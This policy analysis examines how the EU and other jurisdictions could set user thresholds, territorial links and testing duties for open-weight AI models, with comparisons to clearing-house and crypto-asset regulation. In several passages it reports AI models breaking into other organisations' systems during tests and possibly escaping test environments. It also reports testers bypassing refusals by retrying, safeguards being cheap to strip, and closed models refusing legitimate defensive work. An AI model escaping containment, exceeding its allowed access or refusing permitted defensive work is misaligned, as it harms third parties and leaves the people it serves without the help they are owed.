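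The number of derivatives of an open-weight model is a poor measure of how many people use them. Counts of Qwen derivatives also vary widely. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's August report, while Alibaba told Fortune there were more than 300,000. Most of these derivatives probably have few users, because 85.6 percent of all models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Derivative counts are more useful for showing which models developers now build on. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, and Lambert and Brand put the share at 70 percent by February 2026.

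### A low and a high estimate for one model

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 5 million monthly users in the EU, and the regulator wants to know whether the open-weight model Alder has crossed it. Three hosted services that run Alder report 1.5 million, 600,000 and 400,000 users. Since some people may use more than one service, the three have between 1.5 million and 2.5 million different users in total.

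To estimate use on firms' own servers, the regulator surveys 10,000 firms, drawn at random from 1.5 million, and finds 13 that run Alder. This scales up to about 2,000 firms, but because of sampling error the true number could be from about 1,000 to 3,300. If these firms have on average between 100 and 300 users each, the total number of users is between 100,000 and about 1 million.

Hugging Face finds that 2 million different accounts and internet addresses in the EU downloaded Alder or a compressed copy in the past year. To estimate how many people run the model on their own computers, the regulator assumes that 5 to 40 percent of these belong to individuals who still use it, or 100,000 to 800,000 people. It raises the upper figure to 1 million to allow for downloads from other sites.

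Two apps run fine-tuned derivatives of Alder and report 1.4 million and 900,000 users. Private use of derivatives might add up to 700,000 more.

| Group | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the three hosted services | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Employees of firms that run Alder themselves | 0.1 million | 1.0 million |
| People who run Alder on their own computers | 0.1 million | 1.0 million |
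| **Total without derivatives** | **1.5 million** | **4.5 million** |
| Users of derivatives | 1.4 million | 3.0 million |
| **Total with derivatives** | **1.5 million** | **7.5 million** |

The low totals assume that everyone in the smaller groups also uses the largest hosted service, and the high totals assume that nobody appears in two groups. If derivatives don't count, both totals are below the 5 million threshold and Alder stays out of the tier. Counting derivatives raises the high total above the threshold but not the low one. Whether derivatives count therefore matters more than any improvement in the survey of firms, which could lower the high total by at most 900,000.

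If derivatives count, the regulator can narrow the range by asking a sample of people which of the five hosted services and apps they use. Suppose the answers show that the 4.8 million reported users are 4 million different people. The low estimate then rises to 4 million, and the high estimate falls only to 6.7 million because up to 2.7 million more people may use copies that no host reports. The threshold is still between the two estimates. If the threshold were 3 million, the same evidence would be enough to place Alder in the tier.

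It would be fairer to impose the heavier duties only when the low estimate crosses the threshold than to presume the high estimate is correct unless the developer disproves it, because Alder's developer has even less information about private use than the regulator does. If only the high estimate crosses it, the regulator could require more frequent reports from the hosts and repeat the survey of firms with a larger sample.

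## When a foreign model falls under a country's rules

When a developer uploads an open-weight model, people in France, Kenya and South Korea can download it the same day. A regulator can apply a threshold for local users only if the country's law covers the developer, who may have no office, staff or customers there. Legislators can choose among four links between a model and a country: the developer has its seat there, the developer offers the model there, people use the model there, or people there rely on its output.

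### Seat, offer, use and output

A country can most simply apply its rules to a model when the developer is headquartered there. The regulator knows whom to contact, can inspect the offices and can collect a fine from local bank accounts. The home country can also act before release, so it is in the best position to stop a developer from uploading dangerous weights. But most countries have no developer of leading models, so a law that covered only local developers would not reach any leading models there.

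A developer that sells access to its model through an API can choose which countries to serve. It can check each caller's internet address and refuse customers with billing addresses in other countries. A virtual private network can still give a caller in Milan a Swiss address, and a reseller in Zurich can pass on requests from Italian customers. But together the two checks keep out most ordinary customers, so a developer that does not use them to exclude a country has in effect decided to serve it.

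Uploading a model's weights does not involve choosing which countries to serve, because one upload makes them available in every country. The developer can require people to fill in a form before downloading and reject those who give a European address. But anyone it accepts can post a copy elsewhere without the form.

Under a link based on use, a model falls under a country's rules when people there run it, whatever the developer intended. South Korea's user test for foreign companies works this way. The developer of an API-only model can usually foresee who will use it, at least among those who call it directly. But the developer of an open-weight model can come under a country's law because of what strangers do with a copy. If a Brazilian laboratory publishes a model for Portuguese speakers and a Polish company builds a popular app on it, a use link would bring the laboratory under Polish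 law even though it had done nothing in Poland.

A country's rules reach furthest when they cover any model whose output is used there. A lender in Vienna might send loan applications to a contractor in Bangalore, who runs a model there and returns a credit score for each applicant. Nobody in Austria uses the model, but Austrians are affected if it is biased. The model's developer can hardly know where its customers' customers send such results, whether or not it released the weights openly.

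| Link | API-only model | Weights on a public site | Role in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | Easy to establish | Easy to establish, and it exists before the upload | None |
| Offer | The developer can block countries | One upload reaches every country | Decides whether the rules apply |
| Use | Developer and hosts can count users by country | Regulators can only estimate it | One of the criteria for designation |
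| Output | Customers know where results go, the developer mostly does not | The same | None, though it matters for finished AI systems |

### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, including a Japanese laboratory that sells its model in France. They do not apply to a French laboratory that sells its model only in Japan. The output link applies only to AI systems, meaning finished products such as the credit-scoring tool. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change these territorial links.

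A foreign developer that offers a model in Europe falls under the rules no matter how few users it has there. Above the compute threshold, a developer with six European customers therefore has the same duties as one with 60 million European users.

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples, including an upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". The developer who uploads the model, rather than the company that runs the repository, is responsible as its provider.

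In one of the nine examples, a company places a model on the market without offering it to anyone, by using it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An American bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans in Spain could therefore have a developer's duties, even if no one outside the bank ever sent the model a request.

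The effect of the words "on the Union market" is less clear for an upload. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final text with an earlier draft and finds that the Commission added a reference to the EU to every example that lacked one. This might mean that an upload counts only if the developer directs it at Europeans. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, for the general meaning of placing on the market. Under that law, authorities decide whether a foreign shop offers its goods in the EU by looking at where it delivers, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. It is not enough that Europeans can open the shop's website.

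Those clues are of little help with open weights, because a repository delivers everywhere, its pages are usually in English, and nobody pays. An authority could look for other signs, such as test results in Polish or a support contract with a German customer. But the Commission also says it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act, which suggests it would treat an ordinary upload open to Europeans as placing the model on the market. Developers should probably assume this reading, although the guidelines do not bind them and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

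The European Commission's publication page lists only one version of these guidelines, dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but everything it describes, including the criterion of 10^23 FLOP, is already in the 2025 version. The first date is probably off by one year, and the second may come from an update to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which summarises the 2025 text. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience requires it, but there is no sign that it had published a revision by the summer of 2026.

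### The authorised representative

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) notes that the developer must do this by written mandate. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. This gives the Commission a point of contact in Europe, but the Commission can't seize the representative's assets to collect fines for breaches of the model rules, because those fines fall on the developer.

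Developers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exception, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. They may not charge for any of this. A developer may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free weights, but it loses the exception if people can access the model only through its own paid platform or a free one with advertisements.

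For instance, a Canadian laboratory that publishes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP under a permissive licence needs no representative, but it still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it trains the next version with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it needs a representative before uploading it, whatever the licence.

The exception spares small laboratories a cost that might lead them to keep their models out of Europe. But it also removes the local contact for the models whose use is hardest to observe. If a foreign open-weight model below 10^25 FLOP became very popular in the EU, the Commission might want to designate it because of its reach, but would first have to find someone to contact. A law could keep the exception but end it once a model passes a user threshold, as South Korea requires a representative only from companies above certain sizes.

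### When a developer stays out and another firm brings the model in

Some models reach the EU market even though their developers want to stay out of it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the EU market when its developer supplies it to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. Someone must then take on the duties of the model's provider.

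The original developer is normally the model's provider. It can avoid that role by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the distribution and use of its model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU. If a company then sells a product containing the model there, that company becomes the model's provider.

Suppose a developer in Singapore licenses a model to a software firm in Toronto, which sells a tutoring app to Spanish schools. If the contract doesn't mention Europe, the EU requires the developer to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, although it has never dealt with anyone in Europe. If the contract excludes Europe, these duties fall on the Toronto firm, which didn't train the model and may not know what the training data contained. When a company modifies a model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself, the Commission limits the required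 documentation to the modification. It offers no such relief to a company that brings a model into Europe unchanged after the developer has excluded that market.

A careful firm would therefore choose another model, which may be what the Commission intends. Oddly, the rule shifts responsibility to a company that sells in the EU, and so has business there to lose, only if the developer excludes the EU. If the developer neither excludes the EU nor complies, it remains responsible, but it is in Singapore, where the Commission can do little.

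### Licences that exclude territories

Two large developers have written geographic exclusions into the licences of open-weight models. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not cover individuals who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, except as end users of products that contain the model. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B, released a few months later, applies everywhere except the EU, Britain and South Korea, and prohibits using the model or its output in those places.

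Meta's restriction depends on who the user is, while Tencent's depends on where the model is used. An American firm may build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Spain without breaking Meta's terms. Because the model then reaches the EU market with Meta's permission, Meta could hardly claim to have excluded the EU clearly and unequivocally, and would probably remain the provider. If the same firm sold a Hunyuan-based app in Spain, it would break Tencent's licence and, under the guidelines, become the provider itself.

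Even Tencent's wording doesn't settle whether the EU's rules apply. The guidelines describe a developer that hands over its model outside the EU, but anyone in Copenhagen can download weights from a public repository, even if the licence forbids it. If a Danish company does so and builds a product, a court could find that Tencent supplied the model in Denmark by leaving the download open, or that the Danish company brought it in. Tencent would have a stronger case that it didn't supply the model there if the repository also blocked European internet addresses. A developer that runs the same model in its own chatbot for Europeans has no such case, because offering the chatbot places the model on the EU market.

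The exclusion can also make a developer lose its open-source privileges. The Commission allows developers to verify users for safety reasons, but not to discriminate unfairly between them, for example by country of origin. Both licences also require large companies to get a separate licence, above 700 million monthly users for Meta and 100 million for Tencent. The Commission lists limits on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. So if either exclusion fails to keep the model off the EU market, its developer must provide the full technical documentation and appoint a representative. It could have avoided both with a permissive licence if the model was below the upper tier.

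In practice, these licences mostly affect companies with legal departments, such as a bank in Frankfurt, which will not build on a model it has no right to use. A student in Kraków probably won't read the terms, and neither Meta nor Tencent has much reason to sue students. Renamed copies of a model may also lack the original licence notice.

Territorial exclusions in a licence also make a model's reach harder to measure. A firm that runs a model in breach of its licence has a reason to deny it in a survey, and a host has a reason to leave the model out of its reports. A user threshold should still count people who use the model despite the exclusion, since a slanted or faulty model affects them just as much. But their number alone should not move the developer into a higher tier if the developer has made a serious effort to keep the model out of the country.

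### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers over general-purpose models in late August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so they must have gone out before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. That date may refer to a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote that weekend.

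Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the first of two sets of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It left out developers it had already been in close contact with.

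The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had shown in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary. Several small open-source developers had published good ones, so a lack of resources does not explain the missing summaries.

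The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic would lose paying customers in Europe if the Commission restricted their models, but a Chinese developer that gives away its weights may have no European revenue to lose.

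The requests are a preliminary step and may lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company doesn't answer, the European Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, under procedures that took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It can require the developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers only when talks are not enough.

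The incidents behind some of the questions also show that the offer link may miss a model that escapes during testing. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A model never offered to anyone could attack a hospital in Porto without meeting any of the market conditions. To cover that case, a law would need a fifth link, to the place where the harm occurs.

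### Developers with no local assets

A fine is a weak threat to a developer with no money in the country. For example, two foreign companies might ignore the Commission. One sells API access and earns €400 million of its €4 billion turnover in the EU. It risks a fine of up to €120 million and, if the Commission restricts its model, the loss of that €400 million a year. The other publishes weights, has a turnover of €50 million and earns nothing in Europe. The Commission can fine it up to €15 million, but would need a foreign court's help to collect the money and would have no European revenue to cut off.

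European data protection authorities have dealt for years with foreign companies that have no office in Europe. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined one of them, the American facial recognition company Clearview AI, €30.5 million, after French, Italian and Greek fines of €20 million each had not changed its conduct. The Dutch authority also warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview's service could expect fines, which it could enforce without help from an American court.

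Authorities can also pressure the companies that distribute a product. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. But Europeans could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them on their own servers, which also kept their data out of China.

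The AI Act gives regulators more power over AI systems than over the models inside them. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct the system or take it off the market. If the operator fails to act, the authority can ban the system nationally. The Commission and the other member states then have up to three months to object. If none objects, the other member states must restrict the system too. The operator may be the company that made, imported or distributed the system, or one that uses it in its business, so the authority will often find an operator within its jurisdiction.

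But the authority can act only if the AI system itself is at fault. The grounds are prohibited practices, failures to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and missing disclosures, such as not telling users that they are talking to a machine. A model developer's failure to publish a training-data summary or assess systemic risks is not one of the grounds. A German chatbot can therefore stay on the market even if the foreign developer of its model ignores the Commission entirely. The national authority can ask the Commission to pursue the developer, but the Commission cannot reach that company either.

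Hosts fall into a similar gap. The Act defines importers and distributors as companies that bring in or supply AI systems, so a European cloud company that only offers a foreign model through its API seems to be neither. Legislators could close the gap by letting the Commission order hosts that do business in the EU to stop offering a model once its developer has ignored repeated requests.

Such an order would work well for an API-only model, because few companies can serve it. For the open-weight model Alder, the earlier estimate implies that the order would affect the 1.5 million to 2.5million people who use the three hosted services, but not the up to 2 million others who use copies on company servers or their own computers. Open weights do make testing easier for the regulator, because the AI Office can download the model without the developer's cooperation. To test an API-only model,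 it needs access from the developer or a host.

### How the EU sorts foreign clearing houses

Financial regulators treat foreign companies more selectively. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one if the other defaults. Many European banks use clearing houses in London or Chicago, whose failure could spread losses across the EU. Under EMIR, its regulation on derivatives trading, the EU sorts foreign clearing houses by how much their failure would hurt it, and leaves supervision of the less important ones largely to their home countries.

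A foreign clearing house may serve European members only if the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recognises it. The European Commission must first find that the home country's rules are equivalent to the EU's, and ESMA must have an agreement with the home supervisor on sharing information. ESMA then places the clearing house in Tier 2 if it is, or is likely to become, systemically important to the EU, and in Tier 1 otherwise.

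ESMA considers five matters: the nature, size and complexity of the business, the effect that a failure would have on the EU, the clearing house's members and their clients, the availability of alternatives, and its links to other financial institutions. Since 2020 a further rule has limited this judgment. ESMA can place a clearing house in Tier 2 only if it exceeds at least one of four amounts:

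- €1 trillion in open positions in securities or exchange-traded derivatives in EU currencies
- €1 trillion in outstanding privately agreed derivatives in EU currencies
- €25 billion in collateral and default fund contributions from EU members
- €3 billion in payments that EU firms have committed themselves to make if the largest members default

All four figures measure the clearing house's business in EU currencies or with EU firms, so a very large clearing house that clears only dollar trades for American banks would stay in Tier 1. The figures protect small clearing houses from an overcautious regulator, but exceeding one does not automatically move a clearing house out of Tier 1, because ESMA still has to weigh the five criteria.

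A Tier 1 clearing house follows its home country's rules, and ESMA mainly monitors whether the conditions for recognition still hold. A Tier 2 clearing house must also meet EU requirements, such as those on capital and collateral, and ESMA can inspect and fine it. A Tier 2 clearing house can ask ESMA to accept compliance with a comparable home-country rule instead, so that it doesn't have to follow two versions of the same requirement.

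In September 2020, as Britain's transition out of the EU was ending, ESMA placed two British clearing houses, LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe, in Tier 2. It placed a third, LME Clear, which clears metals trades, in Tier 1. The Bank of England supervised all three, so the different tiers reflected their importance to the EU rather than the quality of British supervision.

EMIR also lets the Commission refuse to recognise clearing services so important that even direct supervision would not protect the EU enough. European firms must then move their trades. In December 2021, ESMA concluded that three services of the two Tier 2 clearing houses were this important, including LCH's clearing of interest rate swaps in euros. But it advised against withdrawing recognition because the cost to the EU would have exceeded the benefit. The Commission has since extended its equivalence decision for Britain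 to June 2028. Since 2025, the EU has instead required its own firms with large positions in certain derivatives to keep an active account at a clearing house in the EU.

### Whether such deference could work for AI models

An AI rule built on the same principle would classify a foreign model by how many users it has in the country. Suppose the EU relied on home supervisors for foreign models with fewer than 10 million European users and supervised the others itself. A model with 90 million users worldwide, 2 million of them European, would stay with its home supervisor. A model with 30 million users, 25 million of them European, would come under direct EU supervision despite having far fewer users worldwide. This would correct the AI Act's failure to distinguish between a foreign model with six European customers and one with 60 million. It would also help small countries, which cannot staff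 an office to test every model their residents use.

A country can defer to a model's home supervisor only if that supervisor applies similar rules, and most leading models have no such supervisor. An American model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is in the EU's upper tier but below the compute thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and no federal law imposes similar rules. If the EU deferred, it would be relying on a supervisor with no duty to examine the model. China's draft rules on companion chatbots would likewise not cover a Chinese company whose users were all in Europe.

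Whether the EU can rely on another country's tests also depends on the risk. Every government has reasons to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and a careful test in one country is informative in the others. But a home supervisor is unlikely to test for risks that come from a model's reach abroad, such as how it answers questions about Hungarian elections or whether it gives sound medical advice in Greek. It may not regard a slant as a fault if its own government shares or requires it. The EU could accept foreign test results on dangerous capabilities and assess reach risks itself, much as EMIR lets a clearing house satisfy some EU requirements through its home rules and others directly.

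Even when both countries have good rules, the home supervisor must be willing to cooperate. In October 2022 ESMA withdrew its recognition of six Indian clearing houses because it had no adequate cooperation agreements with their Indian supervisors, who objected to foreign oversight. AI developers' test results may be harder to share than a clearing house's accounts because they can include details of how to misuse a model, which governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security.

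Finally, deference under EMIR depends on ESMA's threat to withdraw recognition. A clearing house needs its European members, so it and its home supervisor have a reason to keep ESMA satisfied. The developer of an API-only model is in the same position if it has many European customers. For an open-weight model, the home supervisor's work matters most before the weights are uploaded, when the supervisor can still require changes. If the EU loses confidence in that supervisor a year later, it can order hosts to stop offering the model, but copies that Europeans have already downloaded will keep running.

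## When to test an open-weight model, and who must answer for it

A regulator can wait until an API-only model has many users before testing it, because the developer can still correct, restrict or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. If such a model crosses a user threshold a year after release, some duties come too late to help.

Suppose two models have the same fault, but one is API-only and the other is open-weight. A year after release, each crosses a threshold of 10 million users.

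| Duty that starts at the threshold | API-only model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Still useful | Pointless, because anyone can download them |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | The developer can restrict the model if it fails | The result can only warn others |
| Correct a slant or an error | One update reaches every user | The correction reaches only people who install the new version |
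| Report serious incidents | The developer can find many in its own records | The developer learns only of incidents that others report |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Still useful | Still useful |

Legislators can require tests before release regardless of expected reach, base duties on a forecast of reach, place duties on hosts and large business users after release, or exempt open-weight models from some of the rules.

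### Testing before release

Testing can prevent harm from an open-weight model only if it happens before the weights are published. For some harms, the number of users hardly matters, because one attacker with a copy can cause them. According to a report published by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a single attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

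Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards trained into a model are often easy to reverse once the weights are public. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times. The House committee estimates that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in computing.

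Testers can remove a model's safeguards and train it further on the dangerous task, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. This answers much of the objection a developer might raise, that it can test only the model it has while other people will run versions they have changed. Testers still can't anticipate every tool that someone will later build around the model. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

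Cost is a weaker objection. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Paying experts to build the simulated networks costs far more, but many developers can share the networks.

A test before release can show that a model gives slanted answers about an election, but not how many people will read them. Testing all capable models therefore deals better with capability risks than with reach risks.

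### Whether only the added risk should count

Many supporters of open models argue that a regulator should consider only the risk that a release adds. If three models already online can write the same malware, blocking a fourth achieves little. The argument comes largely from a 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford University. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that, under the brief's approach, policymakers should compare an open release with closed models and with older technology such as web search.

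The added risk depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI published a comparison based on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. For AI capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

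A model can be close to the best in general ability but far behind in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57 on a general index in July, about three points below the strongest closed model. But when British and American government institutes tested it on cyberattacks, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It still did better than GLM-5.2.

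The gap in cyber capabilities may be closing anyway. According to the House committee, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

An open-weight model can add risk even if closed models have the same abilities, because the developer of a closed model can detect an attacker and close the account. If regulators compare a new open-weight model only with older open-weight models, the baseline rises with each more capable release. Suppose a regulator allows any release that scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model on a test of hacking ability. If the best one scores 50 and each new model adds four points, the best model will score 90 after ten releases, all of them allowed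 under the rule.

CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. Such a fixed standard prevents the gradual rise in the example. A regulator could still use the added-risk argument to skip models clearly weaker than those already in circulation.

The lag also gives regulators time to prepare. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, a regulator probably has a few months to develop a test for the open-weight models that will follow. AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

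### Forecasting reach

A forecast would let regulators apply reach-based duties while the developer can still change the model. They could require a developer that expects 20 million users to test its model in all the main languages of the EU before release, and exempt one that expects 2,000. Some evidence for a forecast exists at that stage. Heim and Koessler note that a model's capabilities are a proxy for how widely people will use it. A regulator can also look at how many people used the developer's previous model, whether the new one runs on a phone and what the licence permits.

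But forecasts of a new product's popularity are often wrong, and developers have a reason to forecast low. Suppose past forecasts have been wrong by a factor of up to three in either direction, and the regulator wants to catch every model that will pass 10 million users. It then has to apply the duties to any model forecast to reach about 3.3 million users or more. Some of those models will end up with only 1.1 million.

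A rule could rely less on the developer's honesty by presuming that the successor to a widely used model will also be widely used. But this presumption would miss new developers, whose first successful model may matter most.

A delay between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights would let the regulator count some users instead of forecasting them all. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, 11 days later, which is too short for a monthly user count. If a law required 60 days, the regulator would have at least one full month of figures, and the developer could fix faults that users found before the weights were published. The API count would be a lower bound, since some people will only use the model once they can run it themselves.

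Hospitals, researchers and others who need a private copy would have to wait two months for it. A small laboratory without enough chips to serve the public would also have to pay a host. These burdens seem acceptable for the most capable models, but excessive for the thousands of small ones that few people download.

### Duties for hosts and large business users

After release, the companies that run an open-weight model have most of the remaining control over it. They can install a corrected version, filter the answers or switch to another model, and they often have an office in the country where their users live. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce set security testing practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. Some business users already take precautions. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company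 DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats the output and proposed actions of the models it uses as untrusted.

Hosts can reasonably object that they did not train the model and may not understand its faults. If forty hosts each had to fully assess the risks of the same model, they would also duplicate each other's work. Each company's duties should therefore match what it can do. One laboratory could test the model for everyone, and each host could act on the results and report incidents among its own users.

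Suppose an open-weight model has 12 million users, with 9 million on five large hosts and 3 million on 600 small ones. The model's total could trigger the rule, and each host's own user count could determine how much it has to do. The five large hosts might have to monitor the model for slanted or dangerous answers, while the small ones would only have to install corrections. If duties depended only on the model's total, a company with 5,000 users would take on heavy duties because the model is popular elsewhere.

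People who run private copies remain out of reach. If a model has a political slant, correcting it for three-quarters of its users still prevents much of the harm. Partial coverage helps much less against cyberattacks, because an attacker who expects a host to monitor requests will use a private copy.

### How the EU treats crypto-assets without an issuer

The EU has faced a similar problem with crypto-assets, which can circulate without any company in charge of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), known as MiCA, puts heavier duties on the issuers of "significant" tokens. One type it covers is the asset-referenced token, a crypto-asset meant to keep a stable value by tracking other assets, such as a group of currencies. Article 43, in the rulebook published by ESMA, lists seven criteria:

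- The token has more than 10 million holders.
- The value issued, the market capitalisation or the issuer's reserve exceeds €5 billion.
- The token averages more than 2.5 million transactions and €500 million in transactions a day.
- The issuer is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act.
- The issuer's activities are significant internationally, including the token's use for payments and remittances.
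- The token or its issuers are interconnected with the financial system.
- The issuer also issues another such token or an e-money token, and provides at least one crypto-asset service.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) classifies a token as significant if it meets at least three criteria. National authorities send the EBA the figures at least twice a year. A token can qualify on its first report after authorisation; after that, it must meet the criteria in two consecutive reports. The EBA then takes over supervision from the national authority. If several companies issue the same token, the EBA adds up their figures before applying the criteria, much as an AI regulator would add up a model's users across its hosts.

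Regulators can safely classify a token as significant after its launch, because the issuer still manages the reserve and can comply with stricter rules. Under Article 44, an issuer can also request the classification when it applies for authorisation, if its business plan shows that the token is likely to meet three criteria. This early classification relies on a forecast of the token's reach, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't cover issuers that want to avoid the stricter rules.

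MiCA's rules for issuers do not apply to a crypto-asset that has no identifiable issuer. Recital 22 also excludes services that run in a fully decentralised way, with no intermediary. But MiCA does cover companies that provide services for an asset without an issuer, so an exchange has duties when it trades bitcoin for customers.

An open-weight model usually has an identifiable developer who can answer for its training and for the decision to release it. After release, the model is more like bitcoin. MiCA's approach would place duties on hosts, as it does on bitcoin exchanges, and leave out people who run the model on their own computers. That works tolerably well for risks that depend on a model's reach, but it leaves attackers with private copies outside the rules.

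### What the AI Act spares open-source developers

Exempting open-weight models would protect their benefits. Outsiders can study the models, businesses can avoid depending on a single supplier, and defenders can use them without asking permission. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. According to ComplexDiscovery, leading American closed models had refused to process the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect developers that meet certain conditions.

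Exempting open-weight models completely would let developers avoid testing a model by releasing its weights, after which they could not recall it. A higher compute threshold for open-weight models would have the same effect for models that fall between the two thresholds. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP for closed models and 10^26 for open-weight ones, a company with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to test it before selling API access but not before giving the weights away. Legislators can avoid this by exempting developers of open-weight models only from duties that openness makes less necessary.

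The AI Act largely follows that approach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source developers below the upper tier need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare separate documentation for companies that build on the model. The reasoning is that anyone can already examine the published weights and the information about the model's architecture and use. The duties on training data and copyright remain, because the weights reveal little about either.

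The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk tier. Publishing a model's weights shows how it is built, but not whether it can help someone attack a power grid, and it does not reduce that risk. Recital 112 of the Act also says that early notification is especially important for models whose developers plan to release them as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

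A developer gets no such warning before the Commission designates its model because of reach. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses the open-source exemption. Eighteen months later, the Commission designates the model because millions of Europeans use it. The exemption ends, and the developer must write documentation it had not needed before and reduce risks in copies it cannot change. After six months, it can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. The developer of an API-only model could create such a reason by limiting access, but the developer of an open model has no similar way to reduce its reach.

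### When a firm that modifies a model becomes responsible

Someone other than the original developer may also be responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

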